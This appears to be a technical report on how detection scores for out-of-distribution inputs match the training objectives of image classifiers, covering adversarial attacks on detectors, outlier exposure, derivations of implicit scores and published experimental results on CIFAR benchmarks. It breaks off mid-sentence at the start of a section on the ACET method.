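# Choosing a detection score that fits the training in robust out-of-distribution detection

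## Detection scores, attacks on them, and what it means to match a score to training

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a classifier's training data. Inputs from the training distribution, including new ones, are in-distribution (ID). A network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also give a handwritten digit one of those ten labels, often with high confidence, because it has no other outputs. An OOD detector checks each input and rejects the unfamiliar ones, so that nobody acts on their labels. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mention medical diagnosis, where a system without a detector may misjudge a disease absent from its training data, and driving, where the car should hand control to a person when the scene is unknown.

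An attacker who can change an image slightly can often make a strange input look normal to the detector, or a normal one look strange. Robust OOD detection aims to keep the detector correct despite such changes. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish it from the better-known problem of adversarial robustness, in which the attacker tries to change the classifier's label.

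Most detectors assign each input a single number, the detection score. Robust methods train the network to keep some quantity reliable under attack, but the score may be a different quantity. Few experiments have directly tested how much this difference matters, so the definitions need care.

### From an input to a score

A classifier for $K$ classes first turns the input $x$ into a vector of features $z$, the values in the network's second-to-last layer. A linear layer turns the features into $K$ real numbers called logits, $f(x) = Wz + b$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

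$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The predicted class $\hat y$ is the class with the largest probability.

A detector is a score $s(x)$ plus a threshold $\tau$, and it rejects $x$ as OOD when $s(x) > \tau$. Engineers usually set the threshold using only ID data, so that the detector accepts some high share of it. In this report a higher score means "more OOD", as in *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025), a paper on the robust training method of the same name. Many of the papers that introduced the scores use the opposite sign, which explains the minus signs below.

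| Score | Value (higher = more OOD) | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $-\max_c p_c$ | softmax output |
| Entropy | $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ | softmax output |
| Generalised entropy (GEN) | $\sum_{c \in \text{top } M} p_c^{\gamma}(1-p_c)^{\gamma}$ | softmax output |
| Energy | $E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$ | logits |
| Extra class | $p_{K+1}$ | softmax output over $K+1$ classes |
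| Discriminator | $1 - D(z)$ | output of a second network |
| Mahalanobis | $\min_c d_c(z)$, where $d_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$ | features |
| Relative Mahalanobis (RMDS) | $\min_c d_c(z) - d_0(z)$ | features |
| Simplified Hopfield energy (SHE) | $-z^\top S_{\hat y}$ | features |

All of these except the extra class and the discriminator are post-hoc scores, which means they can be computed from a trained network without changing its weights.

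MSP is the oldest of these scores and still the usual baseline. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it but warned that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. That number is useless as an estimate of the chance that the classifier is right. But real digits tended to get even higher confidence, and a detector needs only that difference.

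Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when every class has the same share. MSP and entropy rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, given the outputs $(0.55, 0.45, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, MSP ranks the first as more OOD because its maximum is lower, while entropy ranks the second as more OOD because its entropy is higher (0.95 against 0.69, with natural logarithms).

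GEN (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) is a relative of entropy designed to magnify small departures from complete certainty. A two-class prediction of 99% against 1% has only 8% of the largest possible Shannon entropy, but with $\gamma = 0.1$ it has 72% of the largest possible GEN value. DEEL's software documentation page *Generalized Entropy* attributes this value of $\gamma$ to the original paper. Because GEN is so sensitive, hundreds of tiny, more or less random probabilities can dominate the sum in a problem with a thousand classes, so it keeps only the $M$ largest. The argument for GEN also assumes that the main term of the training loss is smallest when all the probability falls on one class. If so, inputs close to the training data should get confident predictions, and low confidence suggests that an input is far from that data.

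Energy uses the logits before the softmax discards part of their information. The table gives the version at temperature 1, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They also derived its relation to MSP:

$$\log \max_c p_c = E(x) + \max_c f_c(x)$$

So MSP is energy after a correction for the largest logit. For example, an input with logits $(4, 1, 0)$ has exponentials 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so its softmax output is about $(0.936, 0.047, 0.017)$. Its maximum probability is 0.936, its entropy is 0.274 and its energy is $-\log 58.3 = -4.07$. A second input with logits $(1, -2, -3)$, each lower by 3, has the same softmax output and therefore the same MSP, entropy and GEN scores. But its energy is $-1.07$, which makes it look far more OOD.

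Something similar happens with real images. Liu and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared its scores for one CIFAR-10 image and one photograph of a house number. The confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, nearly useless for telling the two apart, while the energies were $-11.19$ and $-7.11$. This single hand-picked pair illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often it helps.

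The extra-class score requires a network with an output for "none of the above". ATOM, one of the robust methods that Lyons Keenan and colleagues compare, trains such a network on $K+1$ classes and rejects an input when the last class has a high enough probability. Another, ATD, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the discriminator, on the classifier's features. Its output $D(z)$ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means ID.

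The remaining scores use the features directly. The Mahalanobis score uses the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class on the training data and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. It is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by $\Sigma$ to account for the natural spread of the features. The relative form subtracts $d_0(z)$, the same kind of distance to a single Gaussian for the whole training set, which removes the part of the distance that isn't specific to any class. SHE stores one vector $S_c$ per class, the mean feature vector of the correctly classified training inputs, and takes the inner product of the new input's features with the vector of its predicted class; pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.she* has the same formula apart from the sign convention. This inner product depends on the length of $z$ as well as its direction, so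 an input with weak features overall can look OOD even when $z$ points in the same direction as the class vector.

### Measuring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. Guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

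Suppose nineteen ID images score 0.2 and a twentieth scores 0.8, while four OOD images score 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The OOD image has the higher score in 0 + 19 + 19 + 20 = 58 of the 80 pairs of one ID and one OOD image, so the AUROC is 72.5%. A threshold of 0.2 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images (95%) and one of the four OOD images, so FPR95 is 25%.

Changing the detection score can affect FPR95 and AUROC quite differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on the CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC on one of the datasets, photographs of textures, fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Energy helped mainly near the threshold that FPR95 fixes, so someone who needs a different threshold might benefit less.

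Both measures depend only on how the score ranks the inputs. Doubling a score or taking its logarithm changes neither measure, as long as the threshold is transformed in the same way.

### Attacks on the score

Clean detection is detection on unaltered inputs, and robust detection is detection on inputs that an attacker has altered. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, within a budget $\varepsilon$. Most commonly, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. A typical budget is 8/255, which lets each colour channel value go up or down by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This change is hard to see.

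To find a damaging perturbation, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a quantity $J$ to increase and computes, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase $J$. All pixels then take a small step of size $\alpha$ in the helpful direction, the attacker cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and the procedure repeats:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x + \delta^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

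Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$ cuts the result back to that set. When the target is a classifier, $J$ is the training loss for the true label. An attacker targeting a detector follows the gradient of the OOD score instead, as Karunanayake and colleagues point out. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.5/255 in their evaluations. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so although a successful attack proves a weakness, a failed one is only weak evidence of robustness.

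In an ID→OOD attack, the attacker raises a normal input's score until the detector rejects it. A car might then slow down on a clear road. In an OOD→ID attack, the attacker lowers an outlier's score until the detector accepts it, and the car might drive into fog at full speed. A two-sided attack is an evaluation that applies both attacks, covering every ID input and every OOD input.

The two-sided setting, where the attacker can perturb both normal images and outliers, is much harsher than an attack on only one of them. Suppose a normal image scores 0.3, an outlier scores 0.7, and the attacker can move any score by 0.25. Attacking only the normal image raises its score to 0.55, still below 0.7. Attacking only the outlier lowers its score to 0.45, still above 0.3. Attacking both reverses their order, because the normal image now scores higher than the outlier. AUROC under attack can therefore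 fall well below 50%, down to zero if the attacker reverses every pair.

### Two ways of training a classifier

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}(p, y) = -\log p_y$, which is small when the correct class $y$ gets nearly all the probability. Both changes below build on this loss and also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_c p_c \log (p_c / q_c)$, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different.

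Outlier exposure adds a second dataset of auxiliary outliers, $\mathcal D_{\text{oe}}$, and teaches the network to be unsure about them. In the form that Lyons Keenan and colleagues give, with $p(x)$ for the softmax output and $\mathcal U$ for the uniform distribution over the classes, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{OE}} = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D_{\text{in}}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb E_{x' \sim \mathcal D_{\text{oe}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x'), \mathcal U)\big]$$

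The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Since $\mathrm{KL}(p, \mathcal U) = \log K - H(p)$, the second term is smallest when entropy on the outliers is highest. The auxiliary outliers normally differ from those that appear in use, so the method relies on the training generalizing to new outliers.

Robust training, by contrast, changes the inputs. Standard adversarial training runs an attack on each training image, within the budget, and then minimises the loss on the attacked version:

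$$\mathcal L_{\text{AT}} = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} \mathrm{CE}(p(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

TRADES, a later variant, splits the aim in two. One term asks for the right label on the clean image, and the other asks that the softmax output stay nearly the same when an attacker alters the image:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x), p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

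A larger $\beta$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Neither robust loss includes outliers. Both are designed to keep the predicted label correct under attack, so any effect on detection is a side effect.

That side effect is real but limited. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with other classes, as the OOD data and GEN as the score. With outlier exposure, AUROC was 90.63% on clean images and 0.01% under a two-sided attack with budget 8/255, which almost completely reversed the ranking. With TRADES, AUROC fell from 71.74% to 44.45%, a much smaller drop, but the attacked detector was still worse than chance (50%).

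### When the score and the training differ

All three losses are functions of the softmax output. The scores in the table are more varied, and anyone who downloads a trained network can apply any of the post-hoc ones, including one that does not fit the network's training. The implicit score of a training objective is the score that the network would estimate if training minimised the objective perfectly. A matched score ranks inputs in the same order as the implicit score. Its values may differ, because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order.

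The extra-class network is the clearest example of a mismatch. If training succeeds, the network assigns nearly all of an outlier's probability to class $K+1$. MSP or entropy computed over all $K+1$ outputs then indicates a very confident prediction, so the detector accepts the outliers that the network has learned to recognize.

Other cases are less clear. Adding the same amount to every logit changes energy but none of the three losses, as in the example with the logits lower by 3. These losses therefore do not fix the overall level of the logits, yet energy did well on a network trained only with ordinary cross-entropy. Something in the trained network, beyond the loss formula, must have kept that level informative. The match is also unclear for scores computed from features. An attacker needs to move only the quantity that the detector uses. TRADES limits how far an attacker can move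 the softmax output, but a change in the features that the last layer ignores can alter a Mahalanobis distance without changing that output.

Some evidence from clean detection, where there is no attacker, suggests that the best score depends on the training. In the experiments of *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), entropy did not significantly beat MSP on ordinary, overconfident networks, but it improved detection significantly on networks trained with IsoMax, a loss that produces high-entropy outputs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many scores across architectures, datasets and training methods, and found that the group of best-performing scores changed with the geometry of the trained features. Their comparison varies the architecture along with the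 training, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss.

A mismatch will probably often be harmless, too. Features determine logits and logits determine probabilities, so training that shapes the probabilities has to act through the features and logits, and scores with different formulas may rank most inputs alike. Someone who has trained a network with outlier exposure under attack may want to use energy because it did better than MSP on a standard network, but they cannot tell from the formulas alone whether the mismatch will be harmful.

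## Working out which score a training objective teaches

For many losses, a short calculation shows which score goes with the loss, even though the formula alone does not. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the network's ideal output for each of the main objectives that train on auxiliary outliers, and from that the implicit score. The paper's scores run in the opposite direction to those in the table above, so in this section a higher value means "more ID", and a detector rejects inputs with low values.

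### When two scores are equivalent

Bitterwolf and colleagues call two scores $f$ and $g$ equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every pair of an ID and an OOD distribution. They prove that this happens exactly when $f = \phi(g)$ for some strictly increasing function $\phi$.

Two scores that order all inputs alike have the same AUROC, since AUROC depends only on that order. The converse also holds. If the ID distribution always produces the image $x$ and the OOD distribution always produces the image $z$, the AUROC of $f$ is 100% if $f(x) > f(z)$, 50% if they tie and 0% otherwise. Two scores with equal AUROC on all such pairs must therefore order all images alike.

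A score is matched if it is equivalent to the implicit score. Two scores that rank even one pair of inputs in opposite order are not equivalent, even if they have equal AUROC on a benchmark.

### The ideal output at a single input

Suppose the ID training inputs have density $p(x|i)$, the auxiliary outliers have density $p(x|o)$, and the outlier term of the loss has weight $\lambda$. Define

$$p(i|x) = \frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|i) + \lambda\, p(x|o)}$$

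$p(i|x)$ is the probability that $x$ is ID if it comes from a mixture with $\lambda$ outliers for every ID input. With $\lambda = 1$, an image that is nine times as common among ID inputs as among outliers has $p(i|x) = 0.9$.

A perfectly flexible network's output at one input can change without affecting its output at any other. We can therefore minimize the loss separately at each input, where the ID term has weight $p(i|x)$ and the outlier term has weight $1 - p(i|x)$.

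The simplest case is a binary discriminator, a network with one output $D$ that estimates whether the input is ID. At a given $x$ its expected loss is

$$-p(i|x)\log D - \big(1-p(i|x)\big)\log(1-D)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $D = p(i|x)$, so the implicit score is

$$s_1(x) = p(i|x)$$

No score detects outliers better than $s_1$ if the outliers met in use have the same distribution as the training outliers. Dividing the definition of $s_1$ through by $p(x|i)$ shows that it is an increasing function of $p(x|i)/p(x|o)$, whatever $\lambda$ is. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on testing between two distributions, this ratio catches the most outliers at every false-alarm rate. It therefore also has the best possible AUROC, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains.

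A network with an extra class has to divide its probability among $K+1$ outputs. Its ideal output is the true probability of each: $1 - p(i|x)$ for the extra class, and $p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i)$ for class $k$, where $p(k|x,i)$ is the probability of class $k$ given that the input is ID. One minus the extra class's probability is $s_1$ again. But someone might instead take the largest probability among the $K$ real classes, which gives

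$$s_2(x) = p(i|x)\,\max_y p(y|x,i)$$

An input gets a high $s_2$ only if it looks ID and the classifier is confident about its class. The maximum in $s_2$ leaves out the extra class, so $s_2$ avoids the mismatch that arises when MSP is taken over all $K+1$ outputs.

Outlier exposure has no separate output for outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues analyse the version that uses ordinary cross-entropy on the outliers, with a label spread evenly over the $K$ classes. At a given $x$ the expected loss is

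$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i) + \tfrac{1}{K}\big(1-p(i|x)\big)\Big]\log p_k$$

The brackets sum to one, so this is the cross-entropy between two distributions, which is smallest when they are equal. Each ideal $p_k$ is therefore the bracket in front of its logarithm. Taking the largest one, as MSP does, gives

$$s_3(x) = p(i|x)\Big[\max_y p(y|x,i) - \tfrac{1}{K}\Big] + \tfrac{1}{K}$$

The score $s_3$ is specific to MSP. Entropy computed from the same ideal output depends on all the class probabilities, so with more than two classes it can rank inputs differently.

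The direction of the divergence matters too. Cross-entropy against an even label equals $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal U, p)$ plus a constant, whereas the loss as Lyons Keenan and colleagues write it contains $\mathrm{KL}(p, \mathcal U)$. Both are smallest for a uniform output, but they lead to different ideal confidences on inputs that could be either ID or OOD. With two classes and $\lambda = 1$, an input with $p(i|x) = 0.9$ whose class would be certain if it were ID has an ideal confidence of 0.95 under $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal U, p)$ and 0.9999 under $\mathrm{KL}(p, \mathcal U)$. A second input, with $p(i|x) = 0.99$ and a top class probability of 0.97 if it were ID, has ideal confidences of 0.965 and 0.969. MSP therefore ranks the second input higher under $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal U, p)$ and the first higher under $\mathrm{KL}(p, \mathcal U)$. It helps to check which version the training code minimises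 before relying on $s_3$.

### Energy training with margins

Liu and colleagues also built energy into a training objective. To the usual cross-entropy on ID data they add a penalty with two margins, $m_{\text{in}} < m_{\text{out}}$:

$$\mathbb E_{x \sim \mathcal D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb E_{x' \sim \mathcal D_{\text{oe}}}\big[\max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

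ID inputs incur a cost when their energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and outliers when theirs is below $m_{\text{out}}$.

Since a constant added to every logit changes only the energy, an ideal network can satisfy the cross-entropy with the right class probabilities, $p(k|x,i)$, and still choose any energy it needs. Between the margins, the expected penalty at $x$ is $p(i|x)(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1-p(i|x))(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$, and the energy that minimises it is a weighted average:

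$$E^*(x) = p(i|x)\,m_{\text{in}} + \big(1-p(i|x)\big)\,m_{\text{out}}$$

Negative energy is therefore equivalent to $s_1$. With margins of $-23$ and $-5$, for example, an input with $p(i|x) = 0.9$ has an ideal energy of $-21.2$ and one with $p(i|x) = 0.6$ has $-15.8$. (Anyone copying the original settings should note that Liu and colleagues list $-3$ to $-7$ as candidates for $m_{\text{in}}$ and $-15$ to $-27$ for $m_{\text{out}}$. The loss needs the opposite order, so the two lists have probably changed places.)

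The theorem applies to networks trained with this penalty, so it doesn't justify using the energy score on a network trained only with softmax losses. It also shows that MSP would miss everything an energy-trained network had learned from the outliers, because the ideal softmax output contains only the class probabilities $p(k|x,i)$.

### Where the rankings differ

Here are three inputs to a classifier with ten classes.

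| Input | $p(i\|x)$ | Top class probability | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

A is probably ID, but its class is unclear, like a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. B looks less familiar, but if it is ID, its class is almost certain. $s_1$ ranks A above B, while $s_2$ and $s_3$ rank B above A. $s_2$ scores A slightly higher than C, while $s_3$ ranks C above A.

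The two formulas differ by one term, since $s_3 = s_2 + (1-p(i|x))/K$. This term adds up to $1/K$ to the score of an input that looks like an outlier, because outlier exposure spreads an outlier's probability over the real classes. The term shrinks as the number of classes grows. With a hundred classes and the same probabilities, $s_3$ would be 0.451 for A and 0.445 for C, so it would rank A above C, as $s_2$ does.

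The outlier weight $\lambda$ also affects $s_2$ and $s_3$, although it can't change the ranking by $s_1$. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowers $p(i|x)$ to 0.47 for A and 0.13 for B. $s_2$ then becomes 0.24 for A and 0.12 for B, so A now ranks above B.

The score $s_2$ is the probability that the input is ID and the classifier's label is correct. Someone who wants to reject misclassified ID inputs along with the outliers needs a score that combines the two, so $s_2$ is not a worse score in general. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) proves that the best score for this purpose is a sum, $r(x) + \mu\, g(x)$, where $r(x)$ is the classifier's expected error on $x$ if it is ID, $g(x) = p(x|o)/p(x|i)$, and $\mu$ depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is penalized. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution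 detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule of the same form.

Thresholding the product $s_2$ is equivalent to thresholding a sum of that form. If all wrong labels are equally bad, then $r(x) = 1 - \max_y p(y|x,i)$, and a detector that accepts inputs with $s_2(x) \ge t$ accepts exactly those with $r(x) + t\lambda\, g(x) \le 1 - t$. Every threshold on $s_2$ is therefore optimal for some weighting of the possible errors. AUROC and FPR95, however, treat every ID input as one the detector should accept, even if the classifier mislabels it. On those measures, $s_1$ is in theory the best score when the outliers are like those in training.

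### What the experiments found

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using about nine million OpenImages photographs, shrunk to the same size, as auxiliary outliers. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks on seven other datasets: house numbers, classrooms, two kinds of noise, celebrity faces, a broad collection of tiny web images, and CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-100 networks, they replaced CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 and dropped the faces, since "man" and "woman" are CIFAR-100 classes. They computed all three scores from the same extra-class network, so the differences below come from the score alone. The figures are FPR95 percentages.

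| Trained on | OOD images | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | mean of seven sets | 18.83 | 16.52 | 16.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 2.36 | 7.51 | 7.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 72.00 | 55.16 | 55.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | mean of six sets | 31.14 | 33.32 | 33.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 11.58 | 37.06 | 37.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 93.94 | 84.50 | 84.51 |

On average, $s_2$ performs best on CIFAR-10 and $s_1$ performs best on CIFAR-100. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave the same order, with gaps of 3.2 and 4.4 points between $s_1$ and $s_2$. The difference between $s_2$ and $s_3$ was far smaller than the variation between seeds.

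But the averages depend heavily on which test sets go into them. In both halves of the table, $s_1$ is much better on house numbers, and $s_2$ is much better on the other CIFAR set, whose images look most like the ID data. Without the house numbers, the CIFAR-100 means would be 35.0% for $s_1$ and 32.6% for $s_2$, which reverses the result. $s_2$ also has the higher mean AUROC on CIFAR-100, at 90.47% against 88.41%. If the expected outliers closely resemble the ID data, the CIFAR rows are probably a better guide than the means.

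Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained networks with the tiny web images as auxiliary outliers for CIFAR-10. For these networks, the three scores had nearly the same mean FPR95 (7.47%, 7.42% and 7.49%), and on CIFAR-100 images $s_1$ was only 0.6 points worse than $s_2$. Both CIFAR sets came from that web image collection, so these training outliers were much closer to the difficult test images. The classifier's confidence seems to help mainly when the training outliers are unlike the test outliers.

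Across five settings, including one with larger photographs from ImageNet, the extra-class network averaged 19.29% with $s_1$, 19.58% with $s_2$ and 19.62% with $s_3$, a spread of 0.33 percentage points. Outlier exposure averaged 19.53% with its implicit score, $s_3$. A network trained without outliers and scored with MSP averaged 60.83%, so training on outliers mattered far more than the choice among these scores.

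Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a shared model, in which an ordinary classifier and a binary discriminator use the same features but have separate outputs. The discriminator estimates $p(i|x)$, and the classifier estimates the class probabilities. On CIFAR-100, mean FPR95 was 33.01% with $s_2$, which combines the two outputs, and 67.23% with MSP on the classifier's outputs alone. A network trained without outliers had nearly the same error, 67.57%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, 16.00% with $s_2$ against 29.34% with MSP, presumably because training the discriminator also shaped the shared features in a way that made the classifier's confidence more informative. The choice among $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ may therefore make little difference on average, but a score that leaves out the output containing $p(i|x)$ can lose most of the benefit of the training.

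The experiments also cast some doubt on the advantage of energy training. Liu and colleagues had reported an average FPR95 of 3.32% for energy training and 8.53% for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, but they changed the loss and the score together. In the comparison with OpenImages, energy training did worse, at 18.59% against 15.20%. That comparison isn't quite fair either, because the energy network had only ten epochs of fine-tuning with outliers, while the other had a hundred epochs of training. With the tiny web images and each method's original published weights, energy was slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100. Comparisons between published methods often change both the loss and the score. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant diseases, uses the extra output for the extra-class network and MSP for outlier exposure, so it compares $s_1$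 with $s_3$ as well as one loss with another.

### Cases where a score fails

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case in which $s_3$ fails. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin varies by country, and the other is the same everywhere. Half of the training photographs show the common side, and the auxiliary outliers are poker chips. The classifier's best prediction for the common side is a probability of $1/K$ for every country, and outlier exposure trains it to make the same prediction for poker chips. Although coins and chips are easy to tell apart by sight, the common side and the chips both have $s_3 = 1/K$, so no threshold can separate them.

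$s_1$ works here because a discriminator can recognise the coin from either side. $s_2$ is also $1/K$ for the common side, but it is close to zero for a chip if the network gives the chip a low enough probability $p(i|x)$ of being in-distribution. How low depends on the number of classes. With twenty countries, any $p(i|x)$ below 0.05 keeps the chip's score below the coin's. If $p(i|x)$ is higher and the classifier confidently assigns the chip to one country, the chip could still score above a real coin.

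The classifier's confidence can fail in the same way when it is used without information about outliers. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example in which all the known classes are equally likely at every input. MSP is then constant, however likely an input is to belong to an unknown class.

$s_1$ fails when the training outliers are too narrow. In another experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues used only house numbers as auxiliary outliers for CIFAR-10. The shared model's discriminator detected new house numbers perfectly but accepted every image of uniform noise as in-distribution. Its mean AUROC over the other OOD sets was 58.47%, against 90.18% for $s_2$. With the extra-class network, $s_1$ had the better FPR95 (54.31% against 62.98%) but the worse AUROC (83.58% against 89.62%).

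Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $s_2$, from either an extra-class network or a shared model, when the situation is unknown. It can separate the coins from the chips, and it can still use the classifier's confidence when the training outliers are unrepresentative. They call it the safest option but leave open whether it is fundamentally worse than $s_3$ in other situations. The recommendation is only a sensible default, because it rests on one thought experiment and a few experiments with mixed results. Someone who knows what the outliers will look like, and can train on them, has a good reason to prefer $s_1$.

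### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the training loss is perfectly minimised, and real networks can be far from that. If the auxiliary outliers are uniform noise, $p(x|o)$ is constant and $s_1$ is equivalent to the ID density $p(x|i)$. A discriminator trained against noise and a generative model that estimates the density should then rank images in the same order. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Both kinds of model separated noise from photographs perfectly, but with house numbers as the OOD data, the discriminator's AUROC was 71% and one generative model's was 7%. The discriminator's training outliers include practically no photographs, so its ranking of OOD photographs is more or less accidental. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics, that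 density would be an optimal score in a feature space where the OOD data were uniform.

The second assumption is that the outliers at deployment resemble the training outliers. $p(i|x)$ is always defined relative to one particular outlier distribution, and the loss does not constrain the model on inputs that are absent from both training distributions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, with natural images as the auxiliary outliers, improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes but not on handwritten digits.

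The theorems also assume no attacker. The derivations above optimize the network's output at each input independently. When the loss includes attacked inputs, the output at an image also affects the loss of every image within the attacker's budget, so the outputs can no longer be optimized separately. The implicit scores of robust methods are therefore partly inferred.

### A procedure for a new objective

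The same derivation works for most losses that combine ID data with clean outliers.

1. Write the loss as an average over ID inputs plus a weighted average over outliers, and list everything the network outputs.
2. Fix one input $x$. Give the ID term the weight $p(i|x)$ and the outlier term the weight $1-p(i|x)$, and average the ID term over the labels with the probabilities $p(y|x,i)$.
3. Find the outputs that minimise this sum. Note anything that the loss leaves undetermined, such as a constant added to all the logits.
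4. Put the ideal outputs into the score you plan to use and simplify until only $p(i|x)$ and the class probabilities remain.
5. Compare the result with $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. Look for a strictly increasing function that turns one into the other, or for two inputs that they rank in opposite order.
6. Try the score on an ambiguous ID input and a certain outlier, as with the coins, and then on an outlier unlike any in training.

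Changing the outliers' labels, for example, changes $s_3$. *AOE* (2026) analyses outlier exposure with uniform labels and proposes recalibrating them. If an outlier's label gives class $k$ the probability $t_k(x)$ instead of $1/K$, the ideal output for class $k$ in step 3 becomes $p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i) + (1-p(i|x))\,t_k(x)$. An input that is certainly an outlier then has an MSP equal to the largest $t_k(x)$. If its label gives one class a high probability, the outlier can score higher than an ambiguous ID input.

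*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses synthetic feature vectors as outliers and a learned function $\phi$ to turn the energy $E$ into the logit of a binary discriminator. The ideal logit is $\log\frac{p(i|z)}{1-p(i|z)}$, where $z$ is the feature vector, so $\phi(E)$ is equivalent to $s_1$ for those synthetic outliers. The energy itself is a matched score only if $\phi$ is strictly decreasing, which one can check by plotting $\phi$.

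The energy theorem doesn't carry over to every loss with margins. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) raises both the margin and the weight for outliers of common kinds. If an outlier at $x$ has weight $w(x)$ and margin $m_{\text{out}}(x)$, and both stay fixed during training, the ideal energy becomes

$$E^*(x) = \frac{p(i|x)\,m_{\text{in}} + w(x)\big(1-p(i|x)\big)\,m_{\text{out}}(x)}{p(i|x) + w(x)\big(1-p(i|x)\big)}$$

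The ideal energy now depends on the input's weight as well as on $p(i|x)$. With margins of $-23$ and $-5$, an input with $p(i|x) = 0.5$ has an ideal energy of $-14$ if its weight is 1 and $-9.5$ if its weight is 3. If two inputs are equally likely to be ID, the detector would first reject the one that resembles a common kind of outlier.

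## Robust training methods and the score each one protects

When a loss includes an attacker, the ideal output can no longer be calculated separately at each input, but the loss still indicates which scores should be robust. During training, an attack searches for the perturbation that maximizes some quantity, and the network learns to keep that maximum small. Training protects a score if a small maximum also limits how much a perturbation can change the score.

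The confidence is the largest class probability, $\max_c p_c$. The MSP score is minus the confidence because, as in the first section, a higher score means "more OOD".

### Attacking only the outliers

ACET, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf introduced in 2019, was one of the first robust methods. Lyons Keenan and colleagues write its loss as

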